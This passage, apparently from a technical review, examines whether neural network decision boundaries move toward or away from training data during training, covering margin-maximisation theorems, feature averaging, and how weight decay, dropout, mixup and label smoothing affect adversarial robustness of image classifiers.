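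The GrokAlign paper also proves that minimising the loss while limiting the size of the Jacobian leads to alignment, again assuming no offsets. Standard training does not limit the Jacobian's size. In the paper's experiments, the slopes grew during training, and weight decay restrained them only indirectly. GrokAlign, which adds a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, increased both alignment and accuracy under AutoAttack in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

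Their paper also reports a real gain in robustness late in training. They trained a two-layer network on 400 artificial examples, each a list of 40,000 numbers. The label depended only on the first two numbers, and the rest were noise. With a weight decay of 0.1, the network first learned to classify new examples and only later became robust to Gaussian noise added to the irrelevant numbers. Saturation cannot explain this later gain, because generating random noise requires no gradient. However, the task is very different from classifying photographs, the weight decay was 200 times the 0.0005 common on CIFAR-10, and random noise is a milder test than a worst-case attack.

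Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking in its original sense is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets or to networks with artificially large initial weights. They treat late gains in adversarial robustness as an extension of the original idea, citing Prieto and colleagues (2025). They report that the same work identified numerical instabilities in the softmax and proposed a more stable replacement. These instabilities are relevant to both sides of the dispute because the gradients used for training and for attack pass through the same softmax. When the gradient for a training picture rounds to zero, the picture no longer moves the boundary during training, and an attack on it fails.

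### Which differences could reconcile the results?

| Study | Network and data | Batch normalisation | Length of training | Search | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickisch and colleagues | Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST; fully connected, MNIST | Not stated | 40 epochs | DeepFool | Boundary nearer after epoch 1 |
| Papyan and colleagues | VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, seven datasets | Yes | 300 or 350 epochs | DeepFool, divided by picture length | Boundary further after the zero-error point |
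| Humayun and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | No | 200,000 updates | PGD, ε from 0.03 to 0.20 | More robust after about 10,000 updates |
| Su and colleagues | VGG and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 400 epochs | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0% robust accuracy at the end |
| Walker and colleagues | Convolutional, 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures | Not stated | 36,000 updates | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Less robust |

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that they cover different stages of training. Mickisch and colleagues mostly observed a network that was still learning to classify its training images, while Papyan and colleagues began their comparison when training error reached zero. The boundary could move towards the data before that point and away from it afterwards. There is some reason to expect the later movement, because a theorem by Lyu and Li describes the growth of a normalised margin after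 a network has fitted its training data.

Three results fit this explanation badly. On MNIST, Mickisch and colleagues still saw a slight decline after the error had almost vanished. Papyan and colleagues report that most of the improvement came after the error reached zero, which implies that some came before, when the explanation predicts a loss. Walker and colleagues trained for 9,000 epochs on 1,024 pictures, which should be ample time to fit them, yet robustness declined. Late training may be necessary for the boundary to move away from the data, but it isn't sufficient.

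Dividing the distance by the picture's length explains little, because that length stays the same throughout training. The division cannot turn a shrinking distance into a growing one for any single picture. It only gives shorter pictures more weight in the average. An average over 100 pictures per network is noisier than one over 1,000, but noise alone would not produce a consistent rise across many networks.

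Papyan and colleagues reported late gains in networks with batch normalisation, but Humayun and colleagues found that it removes or greatly delays the late gains they saw in their own networks. If both sets of measurements are right, the gains probably have different causes, and the migration of bends cannot be a general explanation for Papyan and colleagues' result.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Papyan and colleagues cut it tenfold after one third and two thirds of training, or after one half and three quarters for ImageNet. Smaller steps let the weights settle, which may affect the boundary regardless of how many epochs have passed. Their comparison of the zero-error point with the last epoch therefore can't separate the effect of longer training from that of any learning rate cut made in between.

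The CIFAR-10 results differ most clearly by type of attack. Humayun and colleagues measured near-complete robustness in their ResNet-18 using PGD, which can stall when gradients saturate, while Walker and colleagues measured a decline using AutoAttack, which is much harder to stall. The two experiments also differ in loss function, weight decay, architecture and number of training images, so the attack may not fully explain the difference in results. Running AutoAttack, or Square Attack alone, on ResNet-18 checkpoints from different points in training would show whether the boundary moved or PGD stalled.

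## Why might gradient descent end at a fragile solution, or take very long to reach a robust one?

Gradient descent keeps changing the weights after training error reaches zero, and theorists have worked out where it ends up in some simple cases. For a linear classifier, with enough training, it finds the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is one reason to expect late gains in boundary distance like those Papyan and colleagues measured. But with even one hidden layer, the same tendency can produce a boundary that passes close to every example, even though a much more robust one exists.

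### Maximum margins in linear classifiers

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved the linear result in 2018. Suppose each label y is +1 or −1, an example's score margin is q = y(w·x), and gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)). If a flat boundary can separate the two classes, larger weights always lower the loss, so the weights grow without limit. But their direction, w/‖w‖, converges to the one that gives the largest minimum score margin for weights of a given length. A linear classifier's boundary distance is its score margin divided by ‖w‖, so this direction also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example.

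An example with a large margin q contributes only about e^(−q) to the gradient. Suppose two examples lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the boundary. When the weights have length 2, the margins are 2 and 4, and the nearer example has about seven times as much influence on the next update as the farther one. When the weights have length 10, the nearer example has about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, the nearest examples therefore come to control the boundary. But their influence also shrinks, and after t updates the length of the weights has grown only in proportion to log t.

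### Lyu and Li's theorem for deeper networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional networks with rectified linear units are homogeneous if they have no offsets after the first layer, and L is then the number of layers. Write θ for all the weights and qₙ for the score margin of training example n. The normalised margin is

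γ = (smallest qₙ) / ‖θ‖^L.

Doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies both the margins and the denominator by eight, so γ stays the same.

The theorem assumes a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and a mild technical condition that almost all networks meet. At some point in training, the loss must be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Training must also follow gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary gradient descent, Lyu and Li had to assume a small enough learning rate and a smooth network, and smoothness excludes rectified linear units.

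Under these conditions, a smoothed version of γ never decreases again. For the exponential loss e^(−q), it is log(1/ℒ)/‖θ‖^L, where ℒ is the total training loss. With N training examples, it differs from γ by at most log N/‖θ‖^L, which vanishes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li also proved that any direction on which the weights settle is a stationary point (KKT point) of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, but it need not be the best solution, or even the best one nearby.

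The normalised margin gives a lower bound on boundary distance if the score margin cannot change too quickly with the input. Scale the weights to length one, and suppose that the margin then changes by at most β per unit of change in the input. A margin of γ cannot reach zero over a distance shorter than γ/β, so for every training example

Δ(x) ≥ γ/β.

For fully connected networks with rectified linear units, β is at most 1, so γ is a lower bound on the distance. The true distance may be far above this bound, so it doesn't necessarily rise when the bound does. The bound also covers only training examples.

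### Margins and distances on MNIST

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 100 and no momentum. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Its normalised margin kept growing but had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. (For these networks, they divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of a power of the total norm.) When they set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the current loss, which offsets the shrinking gradient, the margin reached about 0.0012 in 10,000 epochs, nearly seven times as much. The loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for standard number formats, so they had to rewrite the loss calculation.

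To see whether the boundary had moved as well, they took five checkpoints from a run with the loss-based schedule:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.0012 | 99.1% |

They estimated boundary distances with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that flips the predicted class. On training images, robust accuracy at perturbation sizes below about 0.3 rose with each checkpoint. At larger sizes, it rose over the first four checkpoints, but the last was sometimes no better than the three before it. On test images, all five checkpoints had almost the same robust accuracy up to a size of about 0.2. At larger sizes, it again rose over the first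 four checkpoints, and the last was always clearly better than the first.

Saturated gradients probably do not explain these gains, because the attack uses raw scores rather than softmax probabilities, and the results hardly changed when Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings. But the distances grew more slowly than the margin. Between epochs 935 and 10,000, the margin grew by a factor of about 2.6, while robust accuracy on the training images did not improve at some perturbation sizes. Lyu and Li suggest that β may also have changed during training. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary schedules, because by epoch 935 the loss-based schedule had produced more than twice the margin that the constant rate produced in 10,000 epochs.

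### Why a large normalised margin can go with a small distance

The normalised margin compares the scores with the size of the weights, whereas the boundary distance depends on how steeply the scores change with the input. In a linear classifier the weights are the slope, so the two agree, but in a deeper network they can differ widely. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example.

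Consider an example with 10,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions. Point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, so any two points are about 141 apart. Half the points are labeled +1 and half −1. The network has one hidden unit per point. It adds up the outputs of the units for positive points, subtracts those of the units for negative points, and predicts the sign of the result.

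In a robust version, unit i outputs max(0, xᵢ/50 − 1), so it stays at zero until coordinate i exceeds 50. In a fragile version, it outputs max(0, xᵢ/100), so it responds to any positive value. Both networks score every positive point +1 and every negative point −1.

Adding 0.04 to a positive point in each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative points is a change of length 2.83. In the fragile network, each of the 5,000 negative units then outputs 0.0004. Together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1. In the robust network, none of these units responds, and reaching the boundary takes a change of length 50.

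The fragile network has the larger normalised margin because it achieves the same scores with smaller weights and no offsets. Two hidden units can produce these scores with even smaller weights. One adds up all the positive coordinates and divides by 100, and the other does the same for the negative coordinates.

| Network | Normalised margin | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, with offsets | 0.00005 | 50 |
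| One unit per point, no offsets | 0.005 | 1.41 |
| Two units, one per class | 0.35 | 1 |

(Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves all scores unchanged. The table uses the multipliers that make each network's weights as small as possible.)

The network with the largest normalised margin here has the smallest boundary distance, so a training method that keeps raising the normalised margin leads away from the robust network.

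### Nearly orthogonal points and clusters

Vardi and colleagues proved that training leads to fragile solutions for a whole class of training sets. Each set has m points of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to each other, with a fixed share in each class. The networks have two layers, rectified linear units and any width. By Lyu and Li's theorem, gradient flow takes such a network towards a KKT point once it has fitted the data, and Vardi and colleagues showed that every KKT point is fragile. Subtracting a single vector with a length of order √(d/m) from the positive training points and adding it to the negative ones flips the class of every point. For the same data, there is a network with at least one hidden unit per point that would withstand changes of order √d.

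The proof uses the fact that, at a KKT point, each hidden unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training points. In units that raise the score, positive points enter this sum with a plus sign and negative points with a minus sign, and the signs are reversed in units that lower the score. Let s be the sum of all positive points minus the sum of all negative points. Subtracting a multiple of s from an input cannot increase the output of any unit that raises the score, and it increases the input to every unit that lowers the score. These effects accumulate because the points are nearly orthogonal. The length of s is about √(md), and subtracting a multiple of order 1/m is enough to flip the class, so the perturbation has length of order √(d/m).

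If m is of the same order as d and the points are close enough to orthogonal, the required change stays bounded in length however large d becomes. For random points, the theorem covers only about √d/log d examples, and the change is around d^(1/4) long.

Real training sets usually have more examples than this, so Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000. Moving points a distance well below √d along a single direction still flipped the classification of every point whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the points met that condition. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The labels were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would carry over to new examples.

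Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed this limitation by studying data that form k clusters in d dimensions, where all examples in a cluster share one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are only weakly correlated. Each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 1 in each coordinate. k has to be small relative to d. With random centres and the strongest noise, it can be roughly √d.

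A training set only slightly larger than k is enough for gradient flow to reach a two-layer network that classifies new examples well, even if the network has far more weights than examples. But this network is fragile. According to *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a change of order √(d/k) can make it misclassify a new example, while Frei and colleagues showed that another two-layer network would withstand changes of order √d. At the strongest noise level, an ordinary example lies about √d from its centre, and the trained network still classifies almost all such examples correctly. It therefore withstands random changes much larger than the worst-case change that breaks it.

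### Feature averaging

These theorems describe the limit of infinite training, so they don't rule out a network being robust at some earlier stage. Li and colleagues therefore studied gradient descent over a finite number of updates. They again used a two-layer network, but trained only its first layer, on data whose k cluster centres are exactly orthogonal. After on the order of 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate, the incoming weights of every positive unit are close to a multiple of the average of the positive centres. The same holds for the negative units and the negative centres. They call this feature averaging and proved that it persists for a number of updates roughly exponential in √k, so training longer within that period doesn't help.

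The size of the change follows from the positions of the cluster centres. With k/2 clusters in each class, each class average has length √(2d/k), and the two averages are 2√(d/k) apart. The boundary runs midway between them, at a distance of √(d/k) from every cluster centre. The centres are √(2d) apart, so a boundary that kept them separate could be about √(d/2) from each. For d = 10,000 and k = 100, the first boundary is 10 from each centre, and the second could be about 71 from each.

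The proof assumes very small initial weights, a dimension d of at least order k¹⁰ for k clusters, and a learning rate of at most order 1/d². If the constant in the dimension requirement were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues did not look for the tightest conditions, and the weights still averaged the centres in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

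Gradient descent reached a more robust solution when Li and colleagues used more detailed labels, training a similar network to identify the cluster instead of the class. Each group of units aligned with a single centre. The researchers then grouped the cluster probabilities by class, and the resulting two-class classifier withstood changes of order √d. They also constructed a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but breaks under changes of order √(d/k), though gradient descent did not lead to it.

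Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li earlier proposed a related explanation, which they call feature purification. In their model, standard training leaves small mixtures of many features in the hidden weights, which adversarial examples exploit. Adversarial training purifies the features by removing these mixtures. Both explanations attribute fragility to the mixing of features, but in feature averaging the mixture is the main thing a unit detects, while in feature purification it is a small residue.

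### A changed activation that leads to a robust network

Hidden units can also learn separate clusters without detailed labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the rectified linear unit with one whose output is

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary unit. For an input of length one, a higher p multiplies the ordinary output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x. This weakens the response to inputs that point away from w. It also changes how the unit learns. Suppose a unit's weights have a cosine of 0.6 with one cluster centre of its class and 0.3 with another. Early in training with p = 1, both centres pull equally hard on the weights, so the weights drift towards the average of the two. With p = 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard as the other, and the weights tend to align with it alone.

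Min and Vidal scaled the data so that the cluster centres have length 1. The averaging classifier then breaks at about 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. A classifier with separate units for each cluster withstands changes up to almost √2/2, or about 0.71. They proved these figures for classifiers they had built by hand and only conjectured that training would find such classifiers, though it did in simulations with ten clusters.

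Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for p above 2. They also showed that no classifier can do much better, because the centres of two clusters are √2 apart and changes of length √2/2 make any classifier fail on a sizeable share of examples. The proof uses squared error instead of a classification loss. It also requires every unit to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, which random initial weights do not satisfy in high dimensions, but their simulations also succeeded from random starts. In another simulation, adding layers or switching to a different common activation did not make the network robust.

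| Study | Data | Change that breaks the trained network | What a better network withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | m nearly orthogonal points of length √d | Order √(d/m), on training points | Order √d |
| Frei and colleagues | k clusters, weakly correlated centres of length √d | Order √(d/k), on new examples | Order √d |
| Li and colleagues | k clusters, orthogonal centres of length √d | Order √(d/k), on new examples | Order √d, reached with cluster labels |
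| Min and Vidal | k clusters, orthogonal centres of length 1 | About 1/√k with ordinary units | Almost 0.71, reached with p above 2 |

### How slowly the boundary approaches its best position

Even where gradient descent does lead to the most robust boundary, it can take a very long time to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with two hidden units and one input number:

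f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The training set has two points, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive label. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent on the exponential loss approaches this boundary.

At some stage of training, each unit responds to only one of the two points. From then on, every update increases w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, ½ηe^(−(w₁+b₁)). It also increases b₂ and decreases w₂ by the same amount, ½ηe^(−(b₂−w₂)). The boundary is where the two units cancel:

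x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Each update changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so w₁ − b₁ stays fixed, and so does w₂ + b₂. The two units' updates gradually become equal in size, and the numerator of x* approaches half the sum of these two fixed quantities. This limit is zero only for exceptional starting weights. The updates shrink exponentially as the weights grow, so the denominator grows only like ln t. The gap between the actual and the best distance therefore shrinks like 1/ln t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of updates, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

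With η = 0.1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and no initial offsets, the boundary starts at exactly 0, the best position. It moves to about 0.086 after 200 updates, then slowly back toward 0, reaching 0.059 after 10,000 updates and 0.028 after 100 million. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10²² updates.

This slow rate does not make the classifier fragile. In the example, the boundary never comes closer than about 0.91 to either training point, and the best possible distance is 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved a bound for finite training from a particular range of starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.3, the bound guarantees a gap of only about 0.01 after a million updates. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same dynamics can arise in a part of them, but their theorem doesn't cover larger networks. The theorem shows that training can fail to achieve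 the last few per cent of robustness in this model, whereas feature averaging can eliminate most of it.

Larger steps can speed up the approach. Earlier work showed that for linear classifiers, dividing the learning rate by the loss makes the gap shrink like 1/t, and Lyu and Li use the same idea in their MNIST schedule. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a nonlinear network such steps may overshoot and permanently switch off some units.

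### Batch normalisation, finite training and real images

Unlike these models, many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which makes a layer's output independent of the scale of the weights just before it. Doubling those weights increases ‖θ‖ but leaves the scores unchanged, so the network is not homogeneous in Lyu and Li's sense, and their normalised margin is no longer a fair way to compare networks. In 2022, Kunin and colleagues extended the margin result to a broader family that includes networks with normalisation layers. The fragility theorems still cover only two-layer networks without normalisation, whereas Papyan and colleagues measured deep networks with batch normalisation.

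Ordinary training also stops long before the limit. Under Lyu and Li's theorem, the length of the weights in a network with L layers grows like the Lth root of log t at a constant learning rate, where t is the number of updates. In a four-layer network, going from 10,000 to 100 million updates would lengthen the weights by only about 19%. Feature averaging is more relevant to ordinary training because it appears early.

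Some of the predictions can be tested on photographs, even though photographs do not form orthogonal clusters. Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten, and used both to tell the two groups apart. The ten-class network had higher robust accuracy under PGD as the permitted change grew, and a similar test with odd and even MNIST digits gave the same result. However, they computed the ten-class network's two-group score by adding and subtracting its ten raw scores, which may give it larger margins than the other network has. PGD can stall on large margins, so a test with AutoAttack would be more convincing.

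Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits and attacked them with AutoAttack's version of PGD. Networks with a higher p were more robust and also slightly more accurate on clean images. The theory suggests that the hidden units in these networks would learn individual digits, but they did not. Their responses were more varied at higher p, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this variety explains the gain. Higher p also improved robustness on the ordinary ten-digit task, where each label covers one digit, so these units probably help in other ways besides separating hidden clusters.

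## Do weight decay and other forms of regularisation keep the boundary further from the data?

In linear classifiers, weight decay can keep the boundary away from the data. In deep networks the effect is weaker and harder to measure, partly because weight decay acts much like a change in learning rate when combined with batch normalisation. Label smoothing and mixup have improved measured robustness, but most of the gains disappeared under stronger attacks. Under standard training, the best evidence is for penalising how steeply the output or the loss changes with the input.

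### Two classifiers with the same scores

Suppose every example of one class lies at (1, 0.05) and every example of the other lies at (−1, −0.05). The classes differ by 2 in the large feature and by only 0.1 in the small one. Two linear classifiers without offsets separate them equally well:

| Classifier | Weights | Score at (1, 0.05) | Squared length of weights | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
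| Tilted | (0.1, 18) | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 | 324 | 0.056 |
| Straight | (0.9975, 0.0499) | 0.9975 + 0.0025 = 1 | 0.9975 | 1.0 |

Both classifiers have the same training loss, but the tilted one depends mainly on the small feature, and changing that feature by about 0.056 flips the predicted class.

With plain SGD, weight decay has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. At λ = 0.0005, this adds 0.081 for the tilted classifier and 0.00025 for the straight one, so the straight classifier has the lower total loss. Among weight vectors that give a score of 1, the shortest also puts the boundary furthest from the data, by the distance formula for linear classifiers.

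Weight decay isn't strictly necessary here, because gradient descent on the logistic loss would approach the maximum-margin direction without it, as Soudry and colleagues showed. It matters more when some training examples are noisy or mislabelled.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that strong adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts along directions in which the data barely vary. Such a tilt reduces accuracy very little. In one of their calculations, the variance along one direction is a millionth of that along another. Turning the weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of examples.

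Overfitting can cause the tilt. Suppose the two-feature data also includes an example at (−1, 0.05) that is wrongly labelled positive. It lies 0.1 from the negative examples, so a boundary that fits every label can be at most 0.05 from the nearest example. The classifier that reaches this limit uses only the small feature, and every example lies 0.05 from its boundary. A classifier that did not fit the wrong label could keep its boundary about 1.0 from all the other examples.

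In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), Tanay and Griffin explained how weight decay leads to this better compromise. They wrote the score margin as ‖w‖d, where d is the distance to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified examples. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(‖w‖d)).

For the straight classifier, d is about 1 for ordinary examples and about −1 for the mislabelled one. If the weights have length 20, the mislabelled example has about 500 million times as much influence as an ordinary one, and it pulls the boundary round. At length 0.1 it has only about 10% more influence, so a few hundred ordinary examples easily outweigh it. When the weights are very short, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average of d. For two classes of equal size, this average is

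½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the weights and the line that joins the class averages.

The 2016 paper measured this angle in support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, trained to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST. Across seven strengths of regularisation, the angle ranged from about 4 degrees at the strongest to 83 degrees at the weakest. By the formula above, the average distance at the weakest setting was about an eighth of that at the strongest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Regularisation that was too weak reduced both accuracy and robustness, while very strong regularisation increased the distance but reduced accuracy.

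The benefit disappeared when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the inputs to give every pixel the same variance. The angle was then about 86 degrees, even with the regularisation strength that gave the best accuracy. The two-feature example shows why. Multiplying the small feature by 20 moves the examples to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the shortest weights with a score of 1 become (0.5, 0.5). In the original units these weights are (0.5, 10), which puts the boundary only 0.1 from the data. Weight decay protects against small changes in whatever units the weights act on, and the hidden layers of a network can rescale features freely.

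Weight decay also removes what remains of the random initial weights. In a linear classifier, each gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of training inputs, so without weight decay, a feature that is always zero in training keeps its initial weight. Adding such a feature with a weight of 2 to the straight classifier would reduce its boundary distance from 1.0 to 0.45. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, that weight would shrink to about 0.04 over 78,000 updates, and the distance would return to nearly 1.0. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves a related result for deep linear networks that reconstruct signals from noisy measurements. Training with weight decay makes these networks more robust to random noise in new measurements, but the proof doesn't cover classification or worst-case changes.

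### Why the argument weakens in deep networks

Tanay and Griffin also tested weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST for 50 epochs. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and it took larger perturbations to change the predicted class. They compared perturbations on only one image of each digit. In their experience, weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear.

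One reason is that small weights don't guarantee that the boundary is far from the data in a network with a hidden layer. In the earlier example with 10,000 training points, the most fragile of the three networks had the smallest weights, so weight decay would favour it.

Batch normalisation weakens the argument further. It makes a layer's output independent of the scale of the weights just before it, so weight decay can shrink these weights without moving the boundary.

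What it does change is the size of the training steps, as van Laarhoven (2017) showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so each step is twice as long while the weights are half as long. Relative to the weights, the step is four times as large. The effective learning rate is therefore

η / ‖w‖².

Noisy gradients lengthen the weights and weight decay shortens them, until the two balance at a length proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The effective learning rate is then proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints √(η/λ), which does not follow from its other formulas.) Quadrupling weight decay therefore has about the same long-run effect as quadrupling the learning rate.

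Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-100. With SGD, weight decay raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained a network without weight decay, but after every epoch rescaled each normalised layer's weights to the length they had in a run with weight decay. The rescaling changed the effective learning rate but not the network's predictions, and it recovered almost all of the gain. Adding weight decay to the last layer, which had no batch normalisation, recovered the rest.

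This experiment measured accuracy, not boundary distance. If distance responds the same way as accuracy, changing the weight decay of a batch-normalised network mostly tests the effect of the learning rate. The last layer is an exception, because weight decay there limits the size of the scores and makes saturated gradients less likely. A PGD attack might then succeed more often, which could make the network look less robust even if its boundary hadn't moved.

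Recent work has mostly studied how weight decay affects training rather than boundary distance. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that it slows the rise in sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. In convolutional networks it damped oscillations in training, and in fully connected networks a large enough value kept sharpness well below its usual limit. A loss that is flatter in the weights may also be smoother in the input. Zimmer and Karame (2025) use this link in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* to explain why regularising settings can help against query attacks but hurt against transfer attacks.

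Direct evidence on robustness is mixed. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that the bends near the data thinned out earlier in training when weight decay was higher, in a two-layer network trained on part of MNIST. It also reports that robustness rose late in training on several datasets. But Walker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network became less robust under AutoAttack with weight decay as its only regularisation.

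### Weight decay against adversarial training

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) compared the two methods in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. In a linear classifier with weight vector w, an example at distance d from the boundary has margin ‖w‖d. Training on worst-case changes of length ε replaces this margin with ‖w‖(d − ε). Adversarial training therefore shifts every example towards the boundary, whereas weight decay rescales the margins. Galloway and colleagues considered weight decay safer because too large a shift can push examples across even a good boundary and make training unstable.

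The first experiments used logistic regression on 3s and 7s from MNIST. When every pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, an earlier published classifier misclassified 99% of test digits. Strong weight decay reduced this to 64%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to about 4%. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights reduced the error under attack to 43%. This fits the theory, since an input's ℓ∞ distance from a linear classifier's boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by that sum. The one-step attack is the strongest possible against a linear classifier, so these error rates are the worst case for changes of that size.

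The adversarially trained classifier had about 29% error under the same attack, but changing around 20 well-chosen pixels was enough to defeat it. The classifier with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay of 0.001. The network had about 185,000 weights and no batch normalisation. They compared it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained 32-layer network, which has about 250 times as many weights. They attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps of 2/255.

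Below an ε of 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of robust accuracy, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, but by then accuracy had fallen to around 15%. The small network with weight decay overtook the adversarially trained network only above 40/255. Its advantage was clearer when pixels were randomly swapped. With 26% swapped, it was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained network.

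The gain from weight decay may not carry over to standard training, because the paper's description implies that both small networks also had adversarial training after epoch 50. Both used label smoothing, which can make PGD's results unreliable. The crossing at 40/255 is also doubtful, because 20 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel at most 40/255 from its random starting point. At larger perturbation sizes, the attack could search only part of the permitted region.

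Clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that standard networks with different weight decays reached similar clean accuracy, but that robustness is more sensitive to such settings.

### Dropout and mixup

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each update and scales up the rest. This discourages a network from depending on any single input. It doesn't necessarily move the boundary away, as the two-feature example shows. With half of the inputs dropped and a squared-error loss, dropout adds on average

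(w₁x₁)² + (w₂x₂)²

to the loss. This comes to 0.82 for the tilted classifier and 0.995 for the straight one, so dropout favours the more fragile of the two. Among weights with a score of 1, the penalty is smallest at (0.5, 10), where both features contribute equally to the score and the boundary distance is 0.1. Dropout in hidden layers may act differently, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that dropout did not significantly reduce networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples.

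Mixup trains on weighted averages of two pictures, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. This makes the scores change more evenly between the two examples, which should keep the boundary away from both. But every mixture of (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05) lies on the line between them, and the tilted and straight classifiers give identical scores everywhere on that line, so mixup alone can control where the boundary crosses the line but not the boundary's angle.

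Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017 and tested it on ImageNet. It made networks much more resistant to a one-step attack, but under an iterated attack, the networks with and without mixup both misclassified more than 99% of the images.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the usual target of probability 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds every other score by ln 91, or about 4.5. A network can reach this gap by scaling down its scores, which doesn't move the boundary.

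The fixed target can also make the loss unusually flat near each training image, so gradients there may not point towards the nearest boundary even when they are not saturated. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds that the apparent robustness of label-smoothed models breaks down under attacks with larger steps, restarts or different starting points, and concludes that label smoothing generally brings no real or stable robustness.

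*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports a similar problem in networks that combined label smoothing with one-step adversarial training. The networks kept high clean accuracy and seemed robust to PGD, but masked gradients had inflated their measured robustness. The paper also notes that moderate smoothing can help adversarial training, but too much harms it.

### Noise augmentation

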